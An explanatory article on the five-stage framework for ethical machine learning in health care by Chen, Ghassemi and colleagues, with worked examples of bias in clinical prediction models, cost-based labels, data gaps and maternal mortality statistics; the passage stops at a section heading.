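# Marzyeh Ghassemi's framework for ethical machine learning in health care

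## What is the framework, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The five-stage framework for ethical machine learning in health care is a way of looking for unfairness in medical prediction software. A machine-learning model in medicine is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to predict, for example, a new patient's diagnosis, death or return to hospital. In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) divide the making of such a model into five stages, from choosing a problem to using the model in the clinic, and argue that unfairness can enter at any of them. They are concerned with health disparities, meaning differences in health or care between groups, and particularly with unjust ones.

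Irene Chen, Emma Pierson, Sherri Rose, Shalmali Joshi, Kadija Ferryman and Marzyeh Ghassemi wrote the review, so the framework is joint work even when it is called Ghassemi's. The six came from computer science, health policy and the social study of technology. Chen is first author and Ghassemi is last, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

### How a good average can hide poor results

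Developers usually build a clinical prediction model from electronic health records, the digital histories that hospitals and clinics keep. Each past patient's record supplies information from before the event being predicted, such as age, laboratory results and nurses' notes, and an outcome label, the recorded result that the model should learn to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on patients left out of training, since a model can do well on familiar cases by fitting details that don't apply to other patients. If the test goes well, a hospital may run the model on new patients, whose outcomes are still unknown, and staff may use the scores to decide who gets closer monitoring or a place in a care programme.

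In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) used notes on intensive care patients to predict death in hospital. In each of 50 trials, they trained a model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. Developers now do the same on a far larger scale. *A novel maternal prenatal risk index to predict mortality-weighted severe maternal morbidity* (2026) describes a model built on 6.3 million US deliveries and tested on another 0.8 million.

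The deliveries in that study also show that a model can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. Severe complications occurred in 56,612 of about 7.2 million deliveries, so a model that declared every woman safe would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every severe complication.

Groups of unequal size also distort an average. A model's overall error rate is the average of each group's error rate, weighted by that group's share of the patients. Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A, where the model errs 5% of the time, and 10% to group B, where it errs 25% of the time. The overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%, so the developer can truthfully report 93% accuracy. If a new version lowers A's error to 4% but raises B's to 30%, the overall error falls to 6.6%. The model has improved by the usual measure, but it has become worse for the patients it already served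 badly.

Researchers often report a different summary, the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 2019 intensive care model reached 0.84, but its error rates differed by gender and insurance type. In the 2021 review, Chen and colleagues warn that a model with a high AUC can still have a low true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches), and that the AUC does not show how a model affects particular groups.

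### Where the question came from

Ghassemi came to the problem late in her doctoral work at MIT, where she was training models to predict patient outcomes. In *The downside of machine learning in health care* (Nadis, 2022), she recalls a member of her thesis committee asking whether she had ever checked how well her model worked across different groups of people. Until then she had measured performance over all patients together. MIT News' *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time* identifies the questioner as Leo Celi, a research scientist at MIT, who asked about gender, insurance type and self-reported race. It also suggests that the question had not come up because researchers at the time usually used all available data and trusted the model to find the right features, as neural networks had done with images.

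Ghassemi found that the models often did worse for some groups, including Black women. She told Nadis she had not foreseen that "health disparities would translate directly to model disparities", and was fairly sure many others had not either. She gave this account some years after finishing her doctorate in 2017 and included no figures for the models, so it explains her motive, but evidence of the disparities has to come from other sources.

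The idea also came from Chen's own research. In 2018 Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag published a method for separating the sources of unfairness in a prediction, using hospital deaths as one test case. The 2019 study expands on that method. Its middle author, Peter Szolovits, mentored Ghassemi during her doctorate. According to Community Jameel's *Marzyeh Ghassemi finds the right guiding star*, Ghassemi sparked his interest in AI bias.

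Three texts followed. The 2019 paper, in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, is an original study. Chen and colleagues compared error rates by race, gender and insurance in two models, one predicting deaths in intensive care and the other predicting return to a psychiatric hospital within 30 days. They offered the analysis as a framework for finding unequal effects of AI, though it did not yet include the five stages.

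Chen, Joshi and Ghassemi next published a two-page comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Treating health disparities with artificial intelligence* (2020). The 2021 review cites it once, for the suggestion that models could learn and recommend consistent rules and so give researchers a chance to remove bias from current care. This hope that AI might reduce disparities accompanies the worry that it will deepen them.

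The review sorts about 150 earlier works by the stage of a model's development or use at which each problem arises, and reports no new experiment. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for organizing the work this way. First, the existing principles of bioethics were designed to guide clinical care, and few people had worked out what they require of someone building a model. Second, researchers were discovering the worst cases only after the models had affected patients, and the authors wanted developers to think about ethics from the start. They expected most teams to deal with familiar technical problems, such as accuracy on the task or distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use), but thought teams much less likely to notice existing health inequities or a bias in the outcome label.

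### The five stages and the deaths of Black mothers

The stages, which the authors call a pipeline, follow the order of the work. Problem selection is the choice of what to study and fund. Data collection determines whose health is recorded and how well. Outcome definition is the developers' choice of the label the model will predict. Algorithm development covers choices within the software, such as which patient features to use and what kind of error to minimise. Post-deployment considerations begin once a hospital starts using the model, and they include an audit, which examines how the model performs and what effects it has for different groups of patients.

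To show all five at once, Chen and colleagues use the deaths of Black mothers in the United States, who die at three times the rate of white mothers:

1. Problem selection: maternal death is an understudied problem.
2. Data collection: about three quarters of Black women give birth at hospitals that serve many Black patients and have more complications, and data from different hospitals may differ in quality and quantity.
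3. Outcome definition: a general label for maternal complications might overlook conditions that particularly affect Black mothers, such as fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb.
4. Algorithm development: a model may fail to account for societal bias, which the authors think likely explains why Black mothers in Brooklyn's wealthiest neighbourhoods have worse outcomes than other mothers in its poorest.
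5. Post-deployment considerations: a biased risk score could turn into automatic policy in hospitals with many Black patients.

The threefold figure is based on deaths from 1987 to 1990, but recent ratios are similar. Hoyert (2026), in *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*, reports 44.8 deaths per 100,000 live births for Black women and 14.2 for white women, a ratio of about 3.2. Since 2018 the ratio has ranged from roughly 2.5 to 3.5.

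Maternal deaths are few in absolute numbers, with 212 among Black women in 2024, so a model has little data to learn from. Severe complications are much more common. Howell, Egorova and colleagues (2015), in *Black-white differences in severe maternal morbidity and site of care*, put them at more than 100 for every death. A developer who predicts complications instead of deaths is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and has already made a decision about outcome definition.

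The review's description of the hospitals as serving predominantly Black patients needs some correction. Its source, a study by Howell and colleagues, ranked hospitals by the share of their deliveries that were to Black women. The top quarter handled 74% of all Black deliveries, but a hospital could be in that quarter without having a Black majority. Severe complications were more frequent in the top quarter, with rates per 1,000 deliveries, adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics, of 17.3 in the top 5% of hospitals, 16.5 in the rest of the quarter and 13.5 elsewhere.

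How much of the racial gap this explains seems to depend on the place. *Racial and Ethnic Inequalities in Actual vs Nearest Delivery Hospitals*, a study of 6.4 million births in five states, found that Black patients delivered at lower-quality hospitals than white patients. It also cites earlier estimates that hospital quality accounted for 47.7% of the Black-white gap in severe complications in New York City, while hospital choice accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in California. These findings about care make it plausible that the records differ too, which is the subject of the data collection stage, but they do not measure differences in the records.

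The Brooklyn comparison is the weakest part of the review's argument as presented, because it cites a paper on racial bias in pain assessment. City data do support a similar comparison. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Severe Maternal Morbidity in New York City, 2008–2012* (2016) gives rates of life-threatening complications by race and neighbourhood poverty. Black women in the least poor areas had 336 per 10,000 deliveries, while rates for the other groups shown in the poorest areas ranged from 81 for white women to 309 for Puerto Rican women. These figures cover the whole city and count complications, not deaths, and a woman's postcode is only a rough guide to her income. Later research by Petra Persson and Maya Rossin-Slater found a similar pattern for wealth, with wealthy Black mothers and infants faring worse than the poorest white ones, according to Stanford's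 *Striking Inequalities in Infant and Maternal Health Point to Structural Racism*.

The facts behind the example are mostly right, though some need adjusting. But nobody trained a maternal risk score and traced a bias through the five stages, and the paper's wording ("may", "might", "could potentially") is suitably careful. Developers can use the example to see where to look for bias, but evidence that real models go wrong at these stages has to come from other cases.

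### Why the framework starts from justice

The framework draws on bioethics and public health ethics. Bioethics contributes the principle of justice, which requires an equitable distribution of benefits, risks, costs and resources. Public health ethics, which deals with whole populations, centres on social justice. Chen and colleagues also consider beneficence (acting for the patient's good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), but they apply these mainly to groups of patients rather than individuals.

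Under this framework, the size of a difference between groups does not by itself make it unjust. The gap in maternal deaths counts as unjust because it connects to a history of wrongs against Black women, from gynaecological experiments on enslaved women to forced sterilisation. A reader who thinks injustice requires some present unfairness may not accept this history as sufficient. That reader will probably find the comparisons of richer Black mothers with poorer white ones more persuasive, because they make it hard to attribute the gap to poverty alone, though they do not by themselves identify the cause. In an audit, then, a difference in error rates is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to argue that it is unfair.

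The advantage of starting with groups is clearest at problem selection. When funders neglect a disease, they don't break a promise to any particular patient or misuse anyone's records, so an ethics built around the individual patient gives little reason to object. Comparing groups shows the neglect. Prediction errors can similarly look like bad luck until someone counts them by group and finds a pattern.

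The drawback is that the framework leaves out consent and privacy, as the authors openly state. By contrast, Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018) argue in *Machine learning in medicine* that medical machine learning must offer data protection, transparency and accountability to earn trust. They cite a survey in which 63% of British adults were uncomfortable with the use of their personal data to improve health care. A model could be equally accurate for every group and still be built from records that patients never agreed to share.

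Privacy also affects comparisons between groups, because a hospital can compare groups only if it records who belongs to them. The review gives an example of this conflict in which the US Centers for Disease Control, to protect confidentiality, suppresses county figures for causes with fewer than 10 deaths, which makes maternal deaths harder to study. Leaving privacy out is a fair way to limit a review, but a hospital that wanted to apply the framework would have to consider it.

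*What is Fair?* (2024), a later survey of fairness in health models, covers fairness based on groups, on individuals and on causes. The 2021 review mentions individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar patients similarly, whichever group they belong to, but it works mostly with group fairness, which requires a chosen measure of performance to be similar across defined groups. Comparing groups will not reveal that a model has badly misjudged one woman's risk if it does well for her group on average. The results also depend on who defines the groups. An audit that examined race and gender separately could miss a failure confined to Black women, one of the groups for which Ghassemi's own models had done worse.

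## How can a model become unfair before it is trained?

In the first three stages of the framework, funders choose which illnesses to study, hospitals record some patients better than others, and a developer picks the event the model will predict. Any of these can put a group at a disadvantage before anyone writes the software. A hospital can compare the model's errors across groups only once the model exists.

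### Which illnesses get studied

Research money pays for recruiting patients, recording their symptoms and working out how to measure a disease. An illness neglected by funders lacks all of this, so a model for it costs more to build and will probably work less well. Chen and colleagues give the example of the menstrual cycle, which clinical records often omit even though it affects many aspects of health. Estimates of how many people have endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere, range from 1% to 10%. Developers can't train a model on unrecorded information, and such a wide range makes it hard to tell whether the model finds too many cases or too few.

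The main example compares two genetic disorders of similar severity. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis is more common in white patients. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of US clinical research, spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis, and private funders spend hundreds of times as much. Differences in severity can't easily explain this gap. The comparison covers only funding, so it doesn't show that developers have built fewer or worse models for sickle cell disease, although that would be a reasonable guess.

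White applicants are more likely than Black applicants to win NIH funding, and a larger share of Black scientists' proposals concern the health of communities and populations. In their review, Chen and colleagues infer that unequal awards affect which topics get studied. But a study they cite, by Hoppe and colleagues (2019), found that Black applicants win fewer awards partly because of the topics they choose. Both effects could be real. If funders disfavour the topics themselves, though, a more diverse workforce will not be enough to get them funded.

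Since 2025 the US government has openly chosen not to fund some of these topics. After President Trump told agencies to weed out "equity-related" grants, the NIH issued internal guidance to stop funding certain subjects, according to Higher Ed Dive. Between February and August 2025 it terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. In the first wave, from 28 February to 8 April, 77 of the 694 terminated grants came from the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Spending Cuts at the National Institutes of Health*. Public Health Post's *The Cost of Cutting Health Equity Research* reports that the institute lost nearly 30% of its funding. The NIH's total budget looks little changed,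 as Kim (2026) notes in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved*, so it doesn't show the effect on particular subjects.

The courts have not ended the dispute. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled the terminations illegal and ordered the NIH to restore some grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). A year later federal agencies admitted using keywords, including terms about diversity and gender, to select more than a thousand University of California grants for termination (Zinshteyn, 2026, *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*). In September 2026 researchers filed a class action against the NIH's grant screening (ACLU, 2026, *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints*).

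The scientists losing grants are often from the groups the review was about. UC San Diego's *NIH grant terminations disproportionately impact minority scientists* (2026) describes a survey of 941 scientists with terminated grants, in which researchers from marginalised groups were overrepresented. Respondents may differ from those who didn't answer, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

Two cancelled studies show how funding decisions create gaps in data. The Associated Press' *Scientists are fighting for their halted funds* (2026) describes a Pittsburgh study of why Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to develop Alzheimer's disease. The NIH stopped it in its fifth and final year, after spending more than $8 million. A study at Emory University on racial discrimination and the brain had enrolled 66 of a planned 220 people when its grant ended. A government spokesperson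 told the Associated Press that many such grants had "failed to translate into better health outcomes for minority populations" and that the NIH was moving the money to rigorous research. Even if that is true of past grants, a study that stops early can't show whether it would have helped. Most of the cancelled work was unrelated to machine learning, but future developers will have less data on these patients.

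### Who is missing from the data

Heterogeneous data loss, one of two kinds of data loss that Chen and colleagues distinguish, depends on the type of data. Clinical trials, for example, have strict entry rules, and in one analysis 94% of adults with asthma would not have qualified for the trials that defined asthma treatment. Hospital records have other gaps. MIMIC-III, a widely used intensive care database, covers only people who reached one Boston hospital with a largely white patient population. Records also reflect what staff do. In a large study of laboratory tests, information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did.

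Population-specific data loss depends on who the patient is. Undocumented immigrants may avoid hospitals for fear of deportation. Autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship, though the policies are unlikely to have made autism itself less common. Combining data sources helps less with this kind of loss than with loss by data type. Someone who didn't qualify for an asthma trial may still have a detailed hospital record, but a person who avoids health care altogether will be missing from most sources. The two categories overlap, since the review lists under data type the finding that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely to have a doctor who uses electronic records, which is equally a loss by population.

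A group can also be included in the training data but badly outnumbered. The review's example is a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from the records of 703,782 adults. It was the most accurate of its kind but did worse for women, who made up 6.38% of the patients in the training data. If that share held for the whole dataset, it contained about 45,000 women, which is still a large sample.

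Training usually minimises the average error over all patients, so men's error gets 93.62% of the weight. A change to the model that lowers men's error by one percentage point therefore improves the average as long as women's error rises by less than 0.9362 ÷ 0.0638, or about 14.7 points. This trade-off arises only where different patterns hold for men and women and the model can't fit both. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results for women to the imbalance, though kidney injury might also be harder to predict from women's records for some other reason.

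Adding women's records to the training data doesn't always make a model fair. The review cites research on chest X-rays in which a small share of images from women made diagnosis less accurate for women. In other research it cites, adding more of those images didn't always fix the problem. Starting from a model trained on balanced data may not help if the developer then trains it further on unbalanced data.

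Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022) argue in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* that the way people collect health data can build social biases into the records. Suppose 10% of women have a disease but doctors record only 70% of the cases. The rate in the records will be 7%. Ten times as many records will give the developer a more precise estimate, but it will still be about 7%, because more data reduces random error without correcting a consistent recording error.

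### When cost stands in for need

Recording errors do the most harm in the outcome label, because training uses the label as the correct answer. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes for billing and can have financial reasons to report too many or too few. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart) from men and get care later, so a label taken from doctors' notes may miss some women who have it. A label can also be accurate but the wrong thing to predict, as in the best-known case.

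Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

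The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Because the researchers had the scores, bills and medical records, they could compare each patient's score with both cost and illness.

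Their test was calibration, which asks whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, it requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E means the average. With cost as Y, the algorithm roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. With illness as Y, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

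The two results fit together because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport, work and child care may contribute, along with mistrust and discrimination, but they don't measure how much each does. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

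To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% relies on knowing how ill each patient actually was, which a real model has to predict.

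A second experiment better indicates what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for under each label.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
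|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, but the group accounted for a smaller share of the costs. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

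Whether the algorithm was unfair depends partly on what it was meant to do. If a hospital wants only to find its most expensive patients, cost is the right label. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable, since the programme aimed partly to save money. But the algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, and it failed to do that. Counting chronic conditions is also imperfect, because undiagnosed patients get a low count and the sickest patient may not be the one who gains most from extra nursing.

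After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label combining health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working on a better version for a future release. The tests used existing data, and the paper has no results for patients selected with the new label. In 2026, Obermeyer was still discussing the industry's progress on KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

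### Can a developer trust a medical measurement?

Cost was obviously a substitute for health, but Ghassemi and Nsoesie extend the worry to data that look like plain facts. They write that machine-learning researchers, themselves included, have sometimes assumed that diagnoses in the records are accurate, that devices measure correctly and that patients received the right treatment. Their essay collects evidence against each assumption. In one study, women had higher rates of high blood pressure and heart failure than men but were less likely to get cholesterol-lowering drugs. A model trained to imitate those prescriptions would learn to undertreat women.

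Their example of a faulty measurement is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. It misreads patients with darker skin when their oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most. They quote researchers with 20 years of experience testing the devices, who said that most of their test subjects had light skin and that manufacturers had probably calibrated the devices on similar people.

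Suppose a hospital treats any reading under 90% as dangerous, and the device reads three points too high for a dark-skinned patient whose true level is 88%. The record will show 91%, and a model that uses the reading as an input will underestimate how ill the patient is. The error is worse if the reading is the label, because the model then learns that such patients are safe, and that prediction will count as correct when the model is tested on other patients' records. An audit by race could miss the error too, because the prediction and the label both contain it. Finding it requires a separate measurement, such as a blood sample. The cost algorithm also looked fair until someone checked it against medical records.

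Sometimes the label is accurate but developers misunderstand what it means. Ghassemi and Nsoesie discuss an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments. It was still biased after personal details were removed, because it used earlier missed appointments, and some patients may have missed those because they couldn't afford transport or child care. Helping patients with such problems reduced missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics.

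The essay makes a good case for checking labels, but it is a collection of examples and doesn't measure how much each bias changes a model's predictions. Some labels are also more doubtful than others. Whether a patient died leaves much less room for judgement than whether she was in pain. The cause of death is more open to judgement than the death itself, as one of the 2021 review's statistics illustrates.

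### Did US maternal deaths really double?

Chen and colleagues report that US maternal mortality more than doubled, from 9.8 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2000 to 21.5 in 2014. Over the same period, states were changing how they counted these deaths. In 2003 the standard US death certificate gained a checkbox for whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or in the year before. Only four states revised their certificates that year, and others followed over the next decade. A state's recorded maternal deaths tended to jump when it added the checkbox.

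MacDorman, Declercq and colleagues (2016) gave the same two figures in *Is the United States Maternal Mortality Rate Increasing?*, five years before the review, to show what happens when researchers add up the raw data without correcting for the change. They compared deaths in the two years before and after each state's revision and used the ratio to adjust the earlier counts. For Washington, D.C., and every state except California and Texas, the adjusted rate rose from 18.8 to 23.8, or 26.6%, while the reported rate rose from 9.9 to 23.0, or 132.3%. Dividing the smaller percentage by the larger, they concluded that 20.1% of the reported increase was real and 79.9% came from better recording.

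That division somewhat exaggerates the effect of recording because the two percentages start from different baselines. The adjusted rise was 5.0 deaths per 100,000 births and the reported rise was 13.1, so about 38% of the increase was real and 62% was due to recording. Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar estimate in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal and Infant Mortality in the United States, 2000-2023* by comparing states that had adopted the checkbox with states that had not yet done so. They attribute 66% of the rise from 2000 to 2019 to the checkbox, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 117%, so the data are compatible with a substantial real increase or with none.

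Other researchers find no real increase. In *Factors Underlying the Temporal Increase in Maternal Mortality in the United States*, the rate in 2014 was 2.17 times the rate in 1999, but 1.09 times when the researchers excluded deaths under two new cause-of-death codes. A 2024 study described in Axios' *Maternal death rates may be sharply overstated* (2024) counted only deaths with pregnancy among the stated causes and found just over 10 deaths per 100,000 in both 1999–2002 and 2018–2021.

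These studies differ on which figures are wrong. MacDorman and colleagues think the old certificates missed many deaths, so the true rate in 2000 was already near 19. According to the 2024 study, the checkbox added deaths that were not maternal, which would put the true rate near 10 throughout. Both errors probably occurred. Earlier research had found serious undercounting, and after the change the certificates listed hundreds of people aged 70 or older as pregnant, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024). On either account, most of the doubling reported in the review did not happen.

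The evidence for the racial gap is more reliable. Park and colleagues also counted deaths excluding the vaguely defined causes that the checkbox had inflated. For 2011–2019, they found 20.5 deaths per 100,000 births among Black women and 5.9 among white women, a ratio of about 3.5.

In the 24 states and Washington, D.C., that had no pregnancy question before the revision, recorded maternal deaths rose from 250 in the two years before it to 483 in the two years after. A model trained on the combined death certificates from these years could rate a woman in a state with the checkbox at nearly twice the risk of a similar woman in a state without it, even though the main difference between them was the form their states used.

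## Which choices in training and use affect fairness?

Even with complete records and a well-chosen label, a developer has to decide which mistakes matter most and which patient details the model may use. The hospital then has to decide how to keep checking the model. These decisions help determine which patients get the wrong prediction, even though they look technical.

### Which mistakes count most

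A loss function is a formula that turns the gap between a model's prediction and the recorded outcome into a penalty. Training minimizes the total penalty, so the formula shapes the predictions. Two common formulas use the size of the error (absolute error) and its square (squared error). Chen and colleagues point out that absolute error draws predictions towards the median outcome and squared error draws them towards the mean. If three similar patients cost $1,000, $2,000 and $12,000 a year, a model trained on absolute error will predict $2,000 for the next such patient, while one trained on squared error will predict $5,000. For a group with a few very expensive members, a model trained on absolute error will predict much lower costs than one trained on squared error.

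Instead of the average loss over all patients, developers could minimise the loss of the worst-served group. If L_g is the average loss in group g and p_g is that group's share of patients, the two goals are:

- average loss: minimise Σ p_g L_g
- worst-group loss: minimise max L_g

In the earlier example, 90% of patients were in group A and 10% in group B, and the model erred on 4% of A and 30% of B, or 6.6% overall. Another model might err on 8% of A and 15% of B, which would raise the overall error rate to 8.7% but halve the rate in group B, the worse-served group. Per 1,000 patients, choosing the second model would prevent 15 errors in group B and add 36 in group A. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may accept that exchange, but someone who counts every error equally will not. Chen and colleagues describe such choices as value judgements. Their emphasis on justice seems to favour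 the second model, but they don't recommend one goal for every case.

Minimising the worst group's loss can also backfire. If B's records are so poor that no model could predict well from them, B's loss will stay high. Group A's loss can then rise almost to B's level without changing the worst group's loss.

Default settings can also affect fairness. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits patients into smaller and smaller sets. By default, the programming language R lets a classification tree keep splitting until a set contains one patient, which can amount to memorising that patient. Chen and colleagues warn that fitting unrepresentative data this closely could disproportionately harm marginalised groups. Developers often choose settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. But cross-validation only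 finds the settings that best meet the developer's goal. If that goal is a low average error, cross-validation can still select a model that does badly for a small group.

### When good treatment hides the danger

A model can predict accurately and still be dangerous to use. In the standard example, which the review retells, patients who arrived at hospital with pneumonia got more aggressive treatment and survived more often if they also had asthma. Models trained on the records therefore rated asthma patients as less likely to die.

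Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of other patients, but asthma patients receive aggressive treatment that cuts their risk to 5%. The records will show death rates of 5% and 10%, so the model will rate asthma patients as half as likely to die. A hospital that used this score to decide who could go home would send asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients among them would have had the same treatment.

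Chen and colleagues call this confounding, which usually means that a third factor influences both a patient feature and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. Here they apply the term to the hospital's treatment policy. Strictly, treatment is a step between having asthma and surviving, so adding it to the model's inputs may not work, because it comes after the patient's arrival and depends on how ill the patient seems. A developer has to model what would happen under each treatment, which is hard to check because nobody observes how the same patient would have done with different care. A sensitivity analysis can partly help by estimating how much a hidden factor could distort the result.

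The same mechanism can work against a group that gets worse care. Patients in the group die more often because of that care, but the model learns to treat group membership itself as a risk factor.

### Making a measure equal across groups

One version of group fairness requires equal true positive rates, so that the model catches the same share of real cases in each group. If Y = 1 means that a patient has the disease, Ŷ = 1 that the model flags the patient, and G is the patient's group, the requirement is

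P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

The review suggests comparing true positive rates for rural and urban patients. If a model flags 160 of 200 urban patients who have a disease and 30 of 50 rural ones, the rates are 80% and 60%. The developer could lower the score at which the model flags a rural patient until it catches 40 of the 50, but it would probably then flag more healthy rural patients too. Equalising true positive rates does not limit these false alarms, and where the disease is more common in one group, equalising one measure can make another less equal. The true positive rate also counts only recorded cases, so it can't reveal that a model misses women whom doctors never diagnosed.

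A developer can also build fairness into training, as a constraint the model must satisfy or a penalty added to the loss. The review gives the example of a formula for paying health insurers, used in a system that affects tens of millions of Americans. The system was known to pay insurers too little for members with certain conditions, including mental illness and substance use disorders, partly because billing codes don't capture these diagnoses accurately. This underpayment gives insurers a reason to keep such people out of their plans.

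Researchers added group fairness constraints or penalties to the regression, the statistical formula that predicts each member's cost. This removed nearly all the underpayment for one group and barely changed the formula's overall fit. When later work included several groups in the loss function at once, underpayment also fell for most of the groups left out. The overall fit probably changed so little because individual medical costs vary so much that correcting the average for one group adds little to the total error.

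Predicting cost makes more sense here than in the care-management algorithm, since the aim is to pay insurers what their members will cost. But if people with mental illness get too little treatment, their past costs will understate the cost of good care. The results concern only predicted payments, and insurers might still find other ways to avoid these members.

### Should a model know a patient's race?

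Doctors use a score to estimate the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean will succeed in a later attempt at vaginal birth. Chen and colleagues object that the score includes race and gives Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than otherwise similar white women. Earlier studies had found a correlation between race and success, but the cause was not well understood. A doctor who sees a low score may recommend another caesarean, which is major surgery. Chen and colleagues warn that using race in the score could widen disparities in maternal deaths.

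Whether an attempt at labour succeeds may depend partly on staff, who often decide when to end it and operate. If staff gave up sooner on Black women, the data would show a lower success rate for those women. A score that included race would then predict a lower chance of success for later Black patients, which could discourage them from trying.

Ghassemi and Nsoesie describe a case reported by the legal scholar Patricia Williams. The hospital had recorded Williams as Black, and an algorithm for osteoporosis care could not produce recommendations for her. When the entry was changed to white, the algorithm prompted for family history and earlier fractures. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates the risk of treating race as an obvious biological fact. Race entries can also be missing or wrong.

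There is still a reasonable argument for using race when the quality of the records differs between groups. For example, 20% of people in each of two equally large groups might have a heart condition that raises their risk of a later emergency from 5% to 30%. If doctors have recorded the condition in 90% of affected patients in group A but only 50% in group B, the true risk among patients with no recorded condition is 5.6% in A and 7.8% in B. A model that doesn't use group membership will estimate 6.7% for all of these patients, which is too low for those in B.

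The argument for giving a model the patient's group reverses when the faulty record is the label. If groups A and B are the same size and 10% of each has a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in A and only 70% of cases in B, a model given the group will learn risks of 10% for A and 7% for B. Without the group, it will predict 8.5% for everyone, which is closer to B's true risk.

| Faulty record | True risk, A and B | Prediction without group | Prediction with group |
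|---|---|---|---|
| An input (patients with no recorded heart condition) | 5.6% and 7.8% | 6.7% for both | 5.6% and 7.8% |
| The label | 10% and 10% | 8.5% for both | 10% and 7% |

Whether a model should use race therefore depends on the case. Including race can correct for a poorly recorded input, but it can also make the model reproduce a biased outcome more exactly. The objection to the childbirth score is strong because the reason for the correlation was unclear, so nobody could tell which effect the race term had. Even when including race helps, it corrects only the group's average. The model in the first example still can't identify which patients in B have the unrecorded heart condition, and better diagnosis would help them more. Chen and colleagues end their review by asking when, if ever, an analysis should use sensitive attributes such as race.

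Deleting race or income from the data doesn't guarantee fairness, because other details can carry the same information, as earlier missed visits did in the appointments algorithm. If 30% of poorer patients missed a visit last year, compared with 10% of others, a penalty for missed visits will fall on poorer patients three times as often, even if the model has no income data.

Removing the attendance history as well would make the predictions less useful, and some patients need help getting to the clinic. If the clinic responds to a high score by double-booking the slot, the patient may get a rushed visit. If it offers transport instead, the same prediction helps the patient. Fairness here depends at least as much on the clinic's response as on the model's inputs.

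### Checking a model in use

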